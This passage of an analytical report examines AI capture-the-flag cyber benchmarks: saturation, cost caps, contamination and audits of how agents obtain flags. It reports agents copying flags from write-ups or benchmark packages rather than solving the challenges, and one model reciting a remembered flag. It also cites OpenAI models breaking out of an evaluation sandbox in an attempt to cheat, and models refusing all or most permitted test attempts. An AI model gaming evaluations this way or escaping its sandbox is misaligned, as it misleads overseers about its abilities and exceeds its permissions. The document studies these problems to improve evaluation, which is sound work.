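Opus 4.6 thus gained seven points without any change to the model. The smaller task set can't explain the whole gain. A 93% rate on 37 tasks equals about 34.4 successes, so even if the model had always failed the two dropped tasks, its rate on the other 35 would be about 98%. For Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives at most 84%, against a corrected 89%. Assuming that the 35 tasks were among the original 37 and that the runs were the same, errors in the string-match grading had hidden several points of real performance.

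A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it, so it can no longer show differences between them. Anthropic called Cybench saturated in the Opus 4.6 card, and said in the Mythos Preview card that it was no longer informative enough about the most capable models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, from July 2026, quotes David Slater of the security company Armadin, who recalled that his firm had written off public cyber benchmarks as "totally saturated" even earlier, by late 2025. Armadin sells testing by AI agents, so Slater has a commercial interest in this view, but the developers' numbers support him.

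The rise from 17.5% to 100% is too large to come only from changes in test method, although the two scores are not strictly comparable. The 2024 agents had few rounds, a short memory and a limit of 6,000 tokens (word fragments) of input, and they faced all 40 tasks. The challenges and their write-ups have also been public for years, and neither card's account of Cybench includes a check for contamination. A perfect score shows that the model reliably produces these flags, but it may do so partly because it has memorised solutions.

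### What a fixed budget buys

The system cards do not give the cost of an attempt on Cybench. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) made cost the main variable. Its tests, run from May to July 2026, gave each model the same simple agent loop with a shell and Python. Each attempt allowed up to three flag submissions and ended once it had used $2.10 of model time. Each model had three attempts at each of 39 tasks, 117 in all. The success rate is the average over those attempts, so the figures are pass@1, like Anthropic's.

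The agents did not know their budget, so the researchers could also calculate afterwards how they would have done with less. If attempt i cost cᵢ dollars and sᵢ is 1 when it succeeded, the success rate under a cap of x dollars is

S(x) = (1/N) × the sum of sᵢ over all attempts with cᵢ ≤ x

This curve can never fall as x grows, so only its steepness is informative. Between caps of $0.80 and $2.10, GPT-5.5 went from 91.5% to 94.0%, DeepSeek v4 Flash from 76.1% to 86.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8, in a June run, from 55.6% to 74.4%. Opus 4.8 would therefore look far weaker on a leaderboard capped at $0.80 than on one capped at $2.10.

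Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did well. In the main results, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% and Kimi K3 86.3%, both ahead of a July run of Opus 4.8 at 76.2%. GLM 5.2 solved 73.5%. In 2024, the best open-weight models had solved 7.5%. DeepSeek v4 Flash reached its score by making many tool calls, averaging 145 per attempt against 21 for GPT-5.5, and it was still solving tasks after 800. It led the June run of Opus 4.8 by 12 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 23.1, so it is fairly clear that DeepSeek did better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

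Kassianik and colleagues call DeepSeek v4 Flash the most cost-efficient model, based on its results at an 80-cent cap. It cost $1.03 per solved challenge at that cap, compared with $1.16 for GPT-5.5 at the full $2.10 cap. When both models had the $2.10 cap, GPT-5.5 was cheaper, as DeepSeek cost $1.45. These figures are triple the cost per successful attempt, because they divide the cost of all three rounds of attempts by the average number of tasks solved in one round. The cost per successful attempt was about 39 cents with GPT-5.5, 48 cents with DeepSeek v4 Flash and $1.06 with Opus 4.8. These totals exclude the cost of the computers that ran the challenges. Prices also change often, so the ranking by cost will probably become outdated sooner than the ranking by skill.

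Some low scores reflected refusals rather than a lack of skill or money. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, a second run of Sol scored 87.2%. The researchers don't attribute the whole change to verification, because the date and the provider's systems also differed, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a model in the same family, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. The study counts refusals as failures, so its scores measure what a customer would get from a model, which may be much less than the model can do.

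### Why six strong models recovered only 36%

In August 2026, Milner and colleagues published an audit of how agents obtain their flags. They ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 in the D-CIPHER scaffold with a cap of $3 per attempt. The median recovery rate on Cybench was 36%, well below the 100% that Anthropic had already reported for two models in its own set-up.

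Some possible causes explain little or none of the gap between 100% and 36%. Anthropic omitted five of the 40 tasks, but Mythos Preview would still have scored 87.5% if it had failed all five. Its ten tries per task did not raise its 100%, because the number of attempts affects pass@30, not pass@1. Stricter marking doesn't explain the 36% either, since that figure counts every run in which a valid flag appeared, however the agent got it.

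The choice of models explains part of the gap. Mythos Preview was not among the six, and a median describes the middle of a group, while a developer reports its best. The cost study gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it includes five of the same six models:

| Model | Cybench success rate in the cost study | Cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $2.10 |
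| GLM 5.2 | 73.5% | $2.10 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 71.8% | $2.10 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | $0.75 |

The median of the six would have been between about 73% and 75% whatever Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored there. The same models did roughly twice as well with less money. The $3 cap may well have kept D-CIPHER from finding some flags, particularly with Opus 4.8, which benefits from extra spending, but the budget cannot be the main reason for the 36% result.

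The remaining possible explanations are the scaffold and the environment in which it ran. D-CIPHER's agents share one budget and probably use some of it passing information to each other and rereading the same files. Its designers also developed it with much weaker models, which may have needed more supervision. But D-CIPHER does not hold these six models back everywhere, since their median recovery rate in the same study was 87% on challenges from HackTheBox's training platform and 79% on InterCode-CTF. D-CIPHER had already solved 22.5% of Cybench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a much stronger generation of models added surprisingly little.

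Broken connections could produce that pattern, and at least one case is confirmed. In a run on the web challenge Back to the Past, Opus 4.8 could not reach the target. It searched the local network, found no service, then took the flag from a write-up in the organisers' public code repository. That run counted as a recovery. An agent that could neither reach the target nor find the flag online would have counted as a failure, however skilled it was.

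Milner and colleagues excluded 47 runs across their four benchmarks because they could not evaluate them, but they do not report how many of the remaining Cybench runs had an unreachable target. Anthropic does not name the five tasks it left out or give the spending per attempt. Nobody has published results for one model in both set-ups. A direct test would run Opus 4.8 in both scaffolds on the same tasks with the same cap, after checking before every attempt that the server responds. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from D-CIPHER's design, its budget or possible faults in the environment. The 36% is a poor estimate of what these models can do on Cybench, and another team using a different scaffold could easily fall short of 100%.

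### Uses for a saturated benchmark

Cybench still separates models under constraints. At the budgets used in the cost study, success rates ranged from 25.6% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 94.1% for GPT-5.5, excluding models that mostly refused. Testers can therefore use it to compare small models, cheap models and agent programs, provided that each gets the same budget and tasks. They can also use it to check an evaluation setup. If a model solves three-quarters of the tasks in a simple loop but only a third in another setup, the tester should look for a fault in that setup before drawing conclusions about the model.

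Cybench now does little to distinguish the strongest models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100% on it, but their scores differ on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The agent gets a description of each vulnerability and has to reproduce it. When Anthropic ran both models with one attempt per task, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%.

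## CTFusion: the same agents on old challenges and in live competitions

InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench all reuse challenges from past contests, so a model may have seen them in training or an agent may find their solutions online. A live competition largely avoids both problems because its challenges are new and nobody has published write-ups yet. In the summer of 2025, Lee and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST entered agents in five live competitions and ran the same agents on NYU CTF Bench. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones.

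### Six agents under one team name

The study tested six agents, made by running three models in two scaffolds each. Every account in a live contest appears on the public scoreboard as a team, so giving each agent its own account would have added six artificial teams and distorted the human players' rankings. If the agents had shared one ordinary account, they would not have been independent, because once one agent solved a challenge, the contest website would have shown it as solved to the other five.

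CTFusion, the system that the KAIST team built, places a proxy (an intermediary server) between the agents and the contest website. An attempt goes through these steps:

1. The agent requests the challenge description and files through CTFusion, which typically downloads each file from the contest only once.
2. The agent works on the challenge in its own container and sends a candidate flag to the proxy.
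3. If no agent has solved the challenge yet, the proxy submits the flag to the contest and records the result.
4. If another agent has already solved it, the proxy checks the flag itself, without contacting the contest.
5. The proxy tells only the submitting agent whether the flag was correct. The other agents still see the challenge as unsolved if they have not solved it themselves.

The contest therefore receives at most one correct flag per challenge. The proxy can't identify a correct flag until the contest has accepted one, so it presumably forwards wrong guesses until then. The team account also combines the flags of all six agents, so it can rank above any single agent and perhaps above a few human teams.

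CTFusion works with contests that run on CTFd, an open-source platform. CTFtime listed 192 online contests between January and August 2025. Lee and colleagues could identify the platform for 119 of them, and 45 of those (38%) used CTFd. This gives CTFusion a steady supply of new challenges, though not from every kind of contest.

### About half the solve rate

The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the scaffolds were EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. The results are pass@3, with a cap of about $3 per attempt. The models' training data ended between April 2024 and early 2025, after all the old challenges and before all the live contests.

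The old set contained 180 challenges after repairs and exclusions. For the live contests, the paper lists 16 challenges in CubeCTF, 31 in UIUCTF, 55 in WwCTF and 37 in SekaiCTF, which makes 139, but gives no count for ScriptCTF. Each contest had between 16 and 55 challenges, so the total must lie between 155 and 194. The only total in that range that can produce one of the published solve rates, 5.68%, is 176 (10 solved), and the other five rates fit it as well. ScriptCTF therefore contributed 37 challenges. With these totals, the percentages convert to the following counts:

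| Model | Scaffold | Old challenges solved (of 180) | Live challenges solved (of 176) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 35 (19.4%) | 17 (9.7%) |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 26 (14.4%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 31 (17.2%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 23 (12.8%) | 10 (5.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 22 (12.2%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 19 (10.6%) | 9 (5.1%) |
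| Average | | 26 (14.4%) | 11 (6.3%) |

All six agents did worse in the live contests. The live events ended after about two days, so Lee and colleagues could not repeat the runs often enough to calculate confidence intervals. By a rough estimate that treats the challenges as independent draws, GPT-4.1's drop in EnIGMA was about 2.6 standard errors, and the smallest drop, Claude's in D-CIPHER, was about 1.9. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drops, but the six results aren't six independent confirmations because the agents all faced the same challenges.

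The three models ranked in the same order on the old challenges and in the live contests. With both scaffolds combined, GPT-4.1 found 61 flags on the old set, Gemini 54 and Claude 41. In the live contests they found 26, 22 and 18. Old benchmarks might therefore still rank models correctly even if their scores are too high. But this is weak evidence, because only four flags separate each model from the next in the live results, and with the D-CIPHER scaffold alone, Gemini solved one more live challenge than GPT-4.1.

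The paper also reports each agent's rank based on the flags it captured itself. In CubeCTF, Claude in D-CIPHER ranked 90th of 1,059 teams, while Claude in EnIGMA solved no challenges. The best agent in UIUCTF ranked 335th of 985. In SekaiCTF, five of the six agents solved none of the 37 challenges.

Many failures had little to do with security knowledge. On the old set, 45% of failed attempts ran out of money and 30% ended because a program hung, often while waiting for input that never came. In the other 25%, the agent gave up. Newer models and better scaffolds would probably raise the percentages in both columns of the table, so the difference between old and live challenges is of more lasting interest than the percentages themselves.

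### Harder puzzles or remembered ones

The live challenges may simply have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using CTFtime's contest weights, which reflect participation, past results and community votes. The live contests averaged 39.6, and the contests that the old challenges came from averaged 31.6. They consider the two groups broadly comparable, but by this measure the live contests were about a quarter harder. The measure is crude because each weight applies to a whole event, while a benchmark score depends on the individual challenges.

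SekaiCTF, one of the two highest-weighted live contests, doesn't explain the gap by itself. The six agents found 66 live flags in total, at least one of them in SekaiCTF. Excluding that contest leaves at most 65 flags in 834 pairings of agent and challenge, or 7.8%, still far below 14.4%.

The mix of challenges could also matter. Average solve rates on the old set ranged from 4.8% in forensics to 26.7% in the miscellaneous category, so a live set with fewer miscellaneous challenges would produce a lower score even if no model remembered the old ones. Both scaffolds' designers had reported results on NYU CTF Bench, and some of their choices may suit its challenges especially well.

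Contamination is also plausible, since many of the old challenges had public write-ups before the models' training data ended. All three models could have trained on these write-ups, and each did between 2.2 and 2.4 times as well on the old set as on the live one. Equal contamination would produce this pattern, but so would a harder live set. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects, and they call their results indicative rather than definitive.

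Research on forecasting suggests a way to separate them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on the same questions about events in late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered most of that period, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. On questions resolved after both models' training data ended, DeepSeek did slightly worse, with 0.23 against 0.21. Its advantage on the late-2024 questions therefore probably came from having the outcomes in its training data, since both models faced questions of the same difficulty.

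The same comparison could work for CTF challenges. A contest held in autumn 2024 would be new to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but might be in Gemini 2.5 Flash's training data. If Gemini did better relative to the other two models on that contest's challenges than it does in live contests, contamination would be a likely reason. This test would still measure only averages. Milner and colleagues point out that CTFusion's figures describe groups of attempts and don't show which solves an agent earned.

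### What happened when the agent could search the web

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on the old challenges. Its average solve rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 total solves by three models on 180 challenges each.

The logs contained 71 lookup attempts. In 63, the agent copied a flag from a public source, and in 8 it found a write-up and followed the method. The sources included write-up sites and public code repositories. In one run, the agent found the documentation for NYU CTF Bench, installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it. Lookup was common for challenges of every age, with clear evidence in the logs for 21.8% of those from 2017 and 22.7% of those from 2018.

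By a rough calculation, lookup could explain the whole improvement. If each of the 71 cases produced a separate solve, the agent found 59 flags in other ways, fewer than the 68 that D-CIPHER found without web access. The comparison is inexact because several lookups may concern the same challenge and the agent might have solved some of those challenges anyway. Still, there is little sign that ordinary research contributed much.

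The agent did sometimes use the web for ordinary research. For one binary exploitation challenge, it searched for common techniques, read general tutorials and worked out the solution from the program it had been given. D-CIPHER also solved this challenge without web access, so the search wasn't necessary.

The instructions required the agent to begin with a web search, and the example plan for binary exploitation described that step as research into "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues defend this by arguing that human players also begin by searching for related cases. However, players in a live contest will rarely find a write-up of the challenge they are solving, whereas this agent was working on puzzles with years of published solutions. The experiment shows how easily an agent can find those solutions when told to search, but not how often it would look for them without being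 told to.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage during a search. At the lowest, the search results include URLs that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's identifier. At the next, a page supplies context that narrows the search without giving the answer. At the highest, a page contains the question and its answer. A CTF write-up that includes the flag belongs to the highest level, and a tester who looks only for copied flags would miss the other two.

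A sandbox without internet access stops an agent from looking things up online only if the agent can't get out of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of an internal cyber evaluation in July 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

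To estimate the effect of contamination, Lee and colleagues ran an ablation that kept D-CIPHER's tools and budget the same but added an instruction not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information "about this assignment" and to rely on reasoning alone. They tested only two models because the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available.

| Model | Solved with the usual prompt | Solved with the added instruction |
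|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 of 180 (14.4%) | 17 of 180 (9.4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 of 180 (12.8%) | 18 of 180 (10.0%) |
| Both | 49 of 360 (13.6%) | 35 of 360 (9.7%) |

The agents lost 14 of 49 solves, a relative drop of 29%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success on this benchmark probably comes from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

The drop has other possible explanations. The researchers wanted the models to keep using their general security knowledge, but a model might interpret the instruction as banning that too, because nearly all of its security knowledge comes from training. In the shift-cipher puzzle described earlier, even the idea of trying all 25 shifts is pre-trained knowledge. A model that took the instruction literally would avoid standard methods and solve fewer challenges, even if it had not been trained on any of them.

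Chance may also have contributed to the difference between 49 and 35, which is about 1.6 standard errors by the same rough method as before. Comparing each challenge under both prompts would be more precise, and so would repeating the runs.

The instruction might also have left much of the contamination in place. Li and colleagues tested a similar instruction on nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked the models to forecast events that had already happened, using only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the models' performance on these events and on events after their training data ended, whose outcomes they could not have known. The models' reasoning often did not mention later events even though their forecasts still benefited from knowing the outcomes, so reading the reasoning would not have exposed the problem.

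*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested instructions telling three models to answer as if their training had ended earlier. The instructions worked about 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly for a newer fact, but only about 19.2% of the time when the newer fact influenced the answer indirectly. For example, a model pretending to know nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, not 2021. The same may be true of remembered CTF solutions, since a model could refrain from typing a flag it remembers and still go straight to the right method.

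The 29% could therefore be too high, because the instruction may suppress legitimate knowledge, or too low, because the models may still use remembered solutions. A control run in a live contest would help, because none of the models could remember those challenges. Any drop there would measure how much the instruction hinders legitimate problem-solving. Subtracting that drop from the one on the old challenges would give a better estimate of contamination, though it would still miss remembered solutions that the instruction fails to suppress.

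In their survey, He and colleagues confuse the two experiments. They describe the 71 lookups as flags retrieved from training data and say that excluding them lowered the average solve rate by 29%. The lookups actually came from the agent with web search, and the 29% drop came from the added instruction, not from excluding runs. One chart caption also gives the drop as 29 percentage points, when it was 3.9.

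### Rewriting old challenges

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) instead kept old challenges but rewrote the code the agent receives, so that it looked different but had the same weakness. A model that relied on recognising familiar code should then do worse, while one that understood the puzzle should still solve it.

The Evolve-CTF tool modifies challenges written in Python. It can rename every variable, function and class, and insert comments and redundant code, such as loops and conditional blocks that never run. It can also pass the code through an obfuscator, a separate program that renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the result. It combines these changes to turn each challenge into a family of 24 versions, including the original, and runs a known solution on each new version to confirm that the challenge still works.

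The researchers chose 16 challenges that strong models could already solve, 14 from InterCode-CTF and 2 from Cybench. They tested nine models, some with more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration had five runs on each version of a challenge, with a limit of three flag submissions and 200,000 tokens per run. This gives 1,040 runs for each kind of change.

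| Change to the code | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Extra comments | 97.0% |
| Extra conditional blocks | 95.1% |
| Extra functions | 94.3% |
| Extra loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions together | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscator alone | 28.4% |

New names made almost no difference, so the models evidently didn't depend on recognising the original ones. The combined additions had a much larger effect, even though the tool limited each one to keep the code at a similar length. The models made nearly twice as many tool calls on these versions as on the originals, often to search long files for the few relevant lines.

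The drop from 98.0% to 64.0% does not measure contamination, because rewriting makes the code harder to read, and even a model with no memory of the original would need more tokens to get through it. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures occurred because the model reached its token limit, and only 1.1% because it submitted three wrong flags. Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that a larger token budget might turn some failures into successes.

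The 97.3% also doesn't prove that the models remembered nothing. The rewritten program behaves exactly like the original, so the flag presumably stays the same, and the agent still receives the benchmark's task description. A model that associates the description with a remembered flag could submit that flag without reading the code. New flags would prevent this, but a model that remembered the method could still apply it, because the rewriting preserves the method.

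Three of the 16 challenges required little more than running the supplied program, and nearly all the models solved every version of them. Solving only these three would give a score of about 19%. If the models always solved them, their 28.4% score on obfuscated code means they solved only about 12% of the other 13 challenges. Honarvar and colleagues recommend leaving such trivial challenges out of future tests.

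Anyone can rerun a set of rewritten challenges on a new model, keeping the vulnerabilities and the budget the same, and compare the results on each version with those on its original. But Evolve-CTF so far handles only Python code, and the 16 challenges are easy. A live contest covers the full range of puzzles, and models can't have memorized the solutions, but its challenges are new only until the write-ups appear. Other researchers can repeat the KAIST comparison in new contests, but they can't rerun the five from 2025 under live conditions. Lee and colleagues recommend giving priority to live tests and using old benchmarks as secondary evidence.

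## CTF-ABACUS: checking how the flag was obtained

CTF-ABACUS, the method Milner and colleagues used for their audit, examines each attempt separately, whereas live contests and rewritten challenges test a benchmark's scores as a whole. It uses the log to classify how the agent got the flag, which the researchers call the flag's provenance. In their study, about 73% of the recovered flags followed a visible attack on the target.

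### From a log to a verdict

CTF-ABACUS processes an attempt in five steps:

1. It flattens the log. The agents ran in D-CIPHER, where a planner hands tasks to executors, so one attempt leaves several conversations. CTF-ABACUS merges them into one timeline by inserting each executor's commands and outputs at the point where the planner assigned the task. It drops steps that only pass control between agents.
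2. A language model labels each step with a phase and a technique. The phases come from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide for professional testers: pre-engagement, intelligence gathering, vulnerability analysis, exploitation and post-exploitation. The techniques come from public catalogues for each category of challenge. If an action matches nothing in them, people check the proposed new technique before adding it.
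3. The model looks for the first step that genuinely exploits the target. It has no reference solution, so it has to decide from what the agent did.
4. Ordinary software finds the flag's first appearance and notes whether it came from the test environment, an outside source or the model's own reasoning.
5. CTF-ABACUS compares the two positions and assigns a verdict.

The shift-cipher puzzle from the start of this report could produce any of the four verdicts:

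| Verdict | What the log contains | Example with the shift cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine solve | The flag comes from the target after an exploitation step | The agent's code prints the decoded sentence |
| Undemonstrated exploit | The flag comes from the target with no exploitation before it | The agent opens a file in which the puzzle's author left the decoded flag |
| Looked up | The flag comes from an outside source | The agent copies the flag from a write-up |
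| Agent reasoning | The flag appears only in the model's reasoning | The model writes the flag without running any code |

Under the last verdict, the model may have decoded the sentence in its reasoning or remembered the answer. People therefore reviewed every flag in this group and recorded whether the model had derived, recalled or guessed it, or picked it up from other material in the run.

### Six models on 240 challenges

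The study used the six models and the $3 cap described in the Cybench section. The challenges were the 100 in InterCode-CTF, the 40 in Cybench, 50 from HackTheBox and the 50 in CTFTiny. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) introduced CTFTiny, a small selection from NYU CTF Bench. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each judged all 1,435 attempts, which produced 2,870 profiles. The main results use Claude's labels.

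A valid flag appeared in 1,056 attempts. Based on the paper's percentages and subtotals, 770 of these were genuine solves, 151 were undemonstrated exploits, 8 were lookups and 127 were flags from reasoning. Genuine solves made up 62 to 87% of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. The table gives medians across the six models, which may be why its highest value is 86% rather than 87%.

| Benchmark | Attempts that recovered a flag | Genuine solves among recovered flags | Attempts that reached the exploitation phase | Techniques per attempt |
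|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% | 88% | 6.5 |
| HackTheBox | 87% | 81% | 91% | 5.5 |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% | 64% | 2.5 |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% | 70% | 9.0 |

Agents tried the most techniques and recovered the fewest flags on Cybench. Milner and colleagues interpret this as thrashing, but the number of techniques may also partly reflect faults in the environment. An agent that can't reach its target will also try one technique after another, and in at least one Cybench run the agent couldn't reach its target.

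Agents rarely looked up flags, even though Udeshi and colleagues had given D-CIPHER's container internet access so that agents could install software. The agents had no search tool or instructions to search, and they obtained only eight of their 1,056 flags from outside sources. In KAIST's 540 runs, agents had both and made 71 lookup attempts. The models also differed, but the contrast suggests that agents seldom look for a published flag unless prompted.

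The human reviewers judged that nine flags came from memory. In a DeepSeek V4 Pro run on InterCode-CTF, the agent could not download the program it was supposed to examine and found only empty files in the sandbox. It then called the challenge "well-known" and wrote out the flag. Conventional scoring would count this as a solve, even though the agent had no way to attempt the task.

Recall and lookup together account for 17 flags, compared with 151 that the environment exposed. The count of 17 may understate contamination, because CTF-ABACUS treats a solve as genuine if the agent remembers a method and carries it out.

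### Scores and rankings after rescoring

An execution-backed score counts a flag only if the agent visibly attacked the target first. Under this rule, every model's score fell by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. The paper gives these drops as percentages, but they must be percentage points, because the success rate across all evaluable attempts fell from about 76% to about 55%. That is a drop of 21 points, but it removes 27% of the flags. The average drop was 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 points on InterCode-CTF.

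The order of the models also changed. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for exact reversal. The rank correlation between the usual scores and the execution-backed ones was 0.60 overall, 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on HackTheBox. With six models, Spearman's rank correlation, a common version, is 0.60 if, for example, the top model drops to fourth place and the last two swap.

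These ranking changes reflect small differences in score. The models' overall losses differ by at most 5.2 points, so two models can switch order overall only if their original scores were within 5.2 points. On 240 challenges, the difference between two success rates near 76% has a standard error of about 3.9 points, by the same rough method as before, so the original scores couldn't reliably separate those models. On HackTheBox, each flag is worth two points and most models recovered nearly all of them, so a few rejected flags could easily change the order.

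Milner and colleagues also found that the size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. The model explained 0.2% of the variation, less than chance would produce on average, while the benchmark explained 3.7%. They recommend treating the correction as a calibration of each benchmark, not as a penalty for particular models. These results do not contradict the stable model order in the live competitions, where only three models took part.

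### What a strict score undercounts

The human reviewers judged that 115 of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning were validly derived. The execution-backed score rejects all 115, which make up 40% of the 286 rejected flags. If they counted, the overall drop would be about 12 points instead of 21.

A strong model can decode a short cipher or follow a small program without running anything. This is a real skill, and evaluators should count it when testing whether a model can solve the puzzle, but they have more reason to exclude it when testing whether the model can break into a running system.

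Agents recovered at least one flag on 196 of the 240 challenges. On 26 of these, no recovery was execution-backed, but crediting derived flags reduces that number to 10. A tester should repair Robust CBC, because its environment exposed the flag, as the Cybench section described. On the reverse-engineering task rev-76, all six models worked out the flag without carrying out the intended attack, so a tester could reasonably leave that task alone.

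Agents also behave differently on the same challenge. Even with derived flags credited, a third of the 196 challenges had both supported and unsupported recoveries. Only five exposed their flags to all six models. Removing a few obviously faulty challenges would therefore leave most of the problem.

An exposed flag also reveals little about whether the agent could have solved the challenge properly. The agent may have taken the flag because it happened to see it, and stopped there. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define the inflation caused by a shortcut as

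G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

where S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score on the same task without it. Measuring G normally requires a second run with the shortcut closed. CTF-ABACUS instead gives a zero to every run that used one, which amounts to assuming that the agent would have failed otherwise. The 55% is thus better understood as the share of attempts with a demonstrated attack than as an estimate of how many challenges the models could solve.

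*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to review 3,810 successful runs on coding and other agent benchmarks. These judges treated a pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it, while CTF-ABACUS requires evidence in its favour. The two rules could give opposite verdicts on an incomplete log. The paper also patched shortcuts in three case studies and ran fresh attempts. The CTF study has no reruns of this kind.

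### Why a keyword search is not enough

Reconstructing entire logs is laborious, so Milner and colleagues tested a simpler detector. It finds the command that first produced the flag and uses keywords to predict whether the agent had mounted an attack. Its F1 score was only 0.28.

F1 combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the cases it should catch that it does catch. F1 is their harmonic mean:

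F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The harmonic mean runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either measure is low, so a detector can't score well by raising very few alarms or by raising them constantly.

The detector raised an alarm on 29.0% of the flags without a demonstrated attack and 28.2% of those with one, so its keywords barely distinguished the two groups. There were 286 flags in the first group and 770 in the second, which means about 83 alarms were correct and 217 were false. Precision was therefore 0.28 (83/300), recall 0.29, and F1 0.28. Raising an alarm on every flag would have given an F1 of 0.43, with a precision of 0.27 and perfect recall.

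The detector fails because the same command can mean different things. Listing the readable text in a program may be a sensible part of the analysis, or it may display a flag that the author forgot to hide. Summaries of an entire run did little better. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.617, meaning it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of runs, one with a demonstrated attack and one without, 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

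On average, though, the two groups of runs differ. Agents wrote and ran a solution script in 35.7% of runs with a demonstrated attack and 12.2% of runs without one. They reached the exploitation phase in 89% of the runs with a demonstrated attack and 42% of the others, but this comparison is partly circular because the verdict depends on finding an exploitation step. A more independent sign is that agents went on to report their results in only 1.8% of runs with a demonstrated attack, compared with 24.8% of the others. This pattern held on 16 of the 20 challenges where the rates differed.

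### How reliable the verdicts are

Security researchers re-judged 92 attempts without seeing CTF-ABACUS's verdicts or the key steps it had identified. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the attempts it had judged genuine solves and 86.7% of those it had judged undemonstrated exploits, consistent with 72 of 77 and 13 of 15. With only 15 cases, the true agreement rate on undemonstrated exploits could plausibly be from 62% to 96%.

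High agreement can be misleading if most cases belong to one class. Luo and colleagues had two people label 39 runs as legitimate or not, and they agreed on 87.2%. But they would have agreed on about 83% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Their kappa was 0.25, which is low given their high raw agreement. The CTF-ABACUS validation did better, with a kappa of about 0.74, based on observed agreement of 92.4% and chance agreement of about 70.5%. These figures assume that the researchers moved each verdict they rejected into the other class.

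Under the same assumption, the reviewers would have overturned 5 in 77 of all the genuine solves and 2 in 15 of all the undemonstrated exploits. That would change roughly 70 verdicts but lower the share of genuine solves only from 73% to about 70%, so the overall figure is more dependable than the verdict on any one run. Milner and colleagues do not report how often two human reviewers agreed about the same attempt, which would indicate how much certainty is possible. They acknowledge that on trivial or possibly faulty challenges, even a person can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

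An automated audit of the labels also gave them an average score of 98.3 out of 100. This is weaker evidence, because the auditor was a model from the same family as the judge and may make the same mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8, the judge whose labels supply the main results, was also one of the six agents. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as a second judge helps guard against favouritism, and the two judges produced similar overall patterns, but a model from a company with no agent in the study would have been a better choice.

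Another difficulty is that CTF-ABACUS has no reference solutions. An earlier judge, CTFJudge, which came with CTFTiny, compared each log with an expert's write-up. Without a write-up, CTF-ABACUS can accept a legitimate solution that the puzzle's author never thought of, but it can't reliably tell whether an agent carried out the intended attack or a different one, which is what a benchmark's designer would most like to know.

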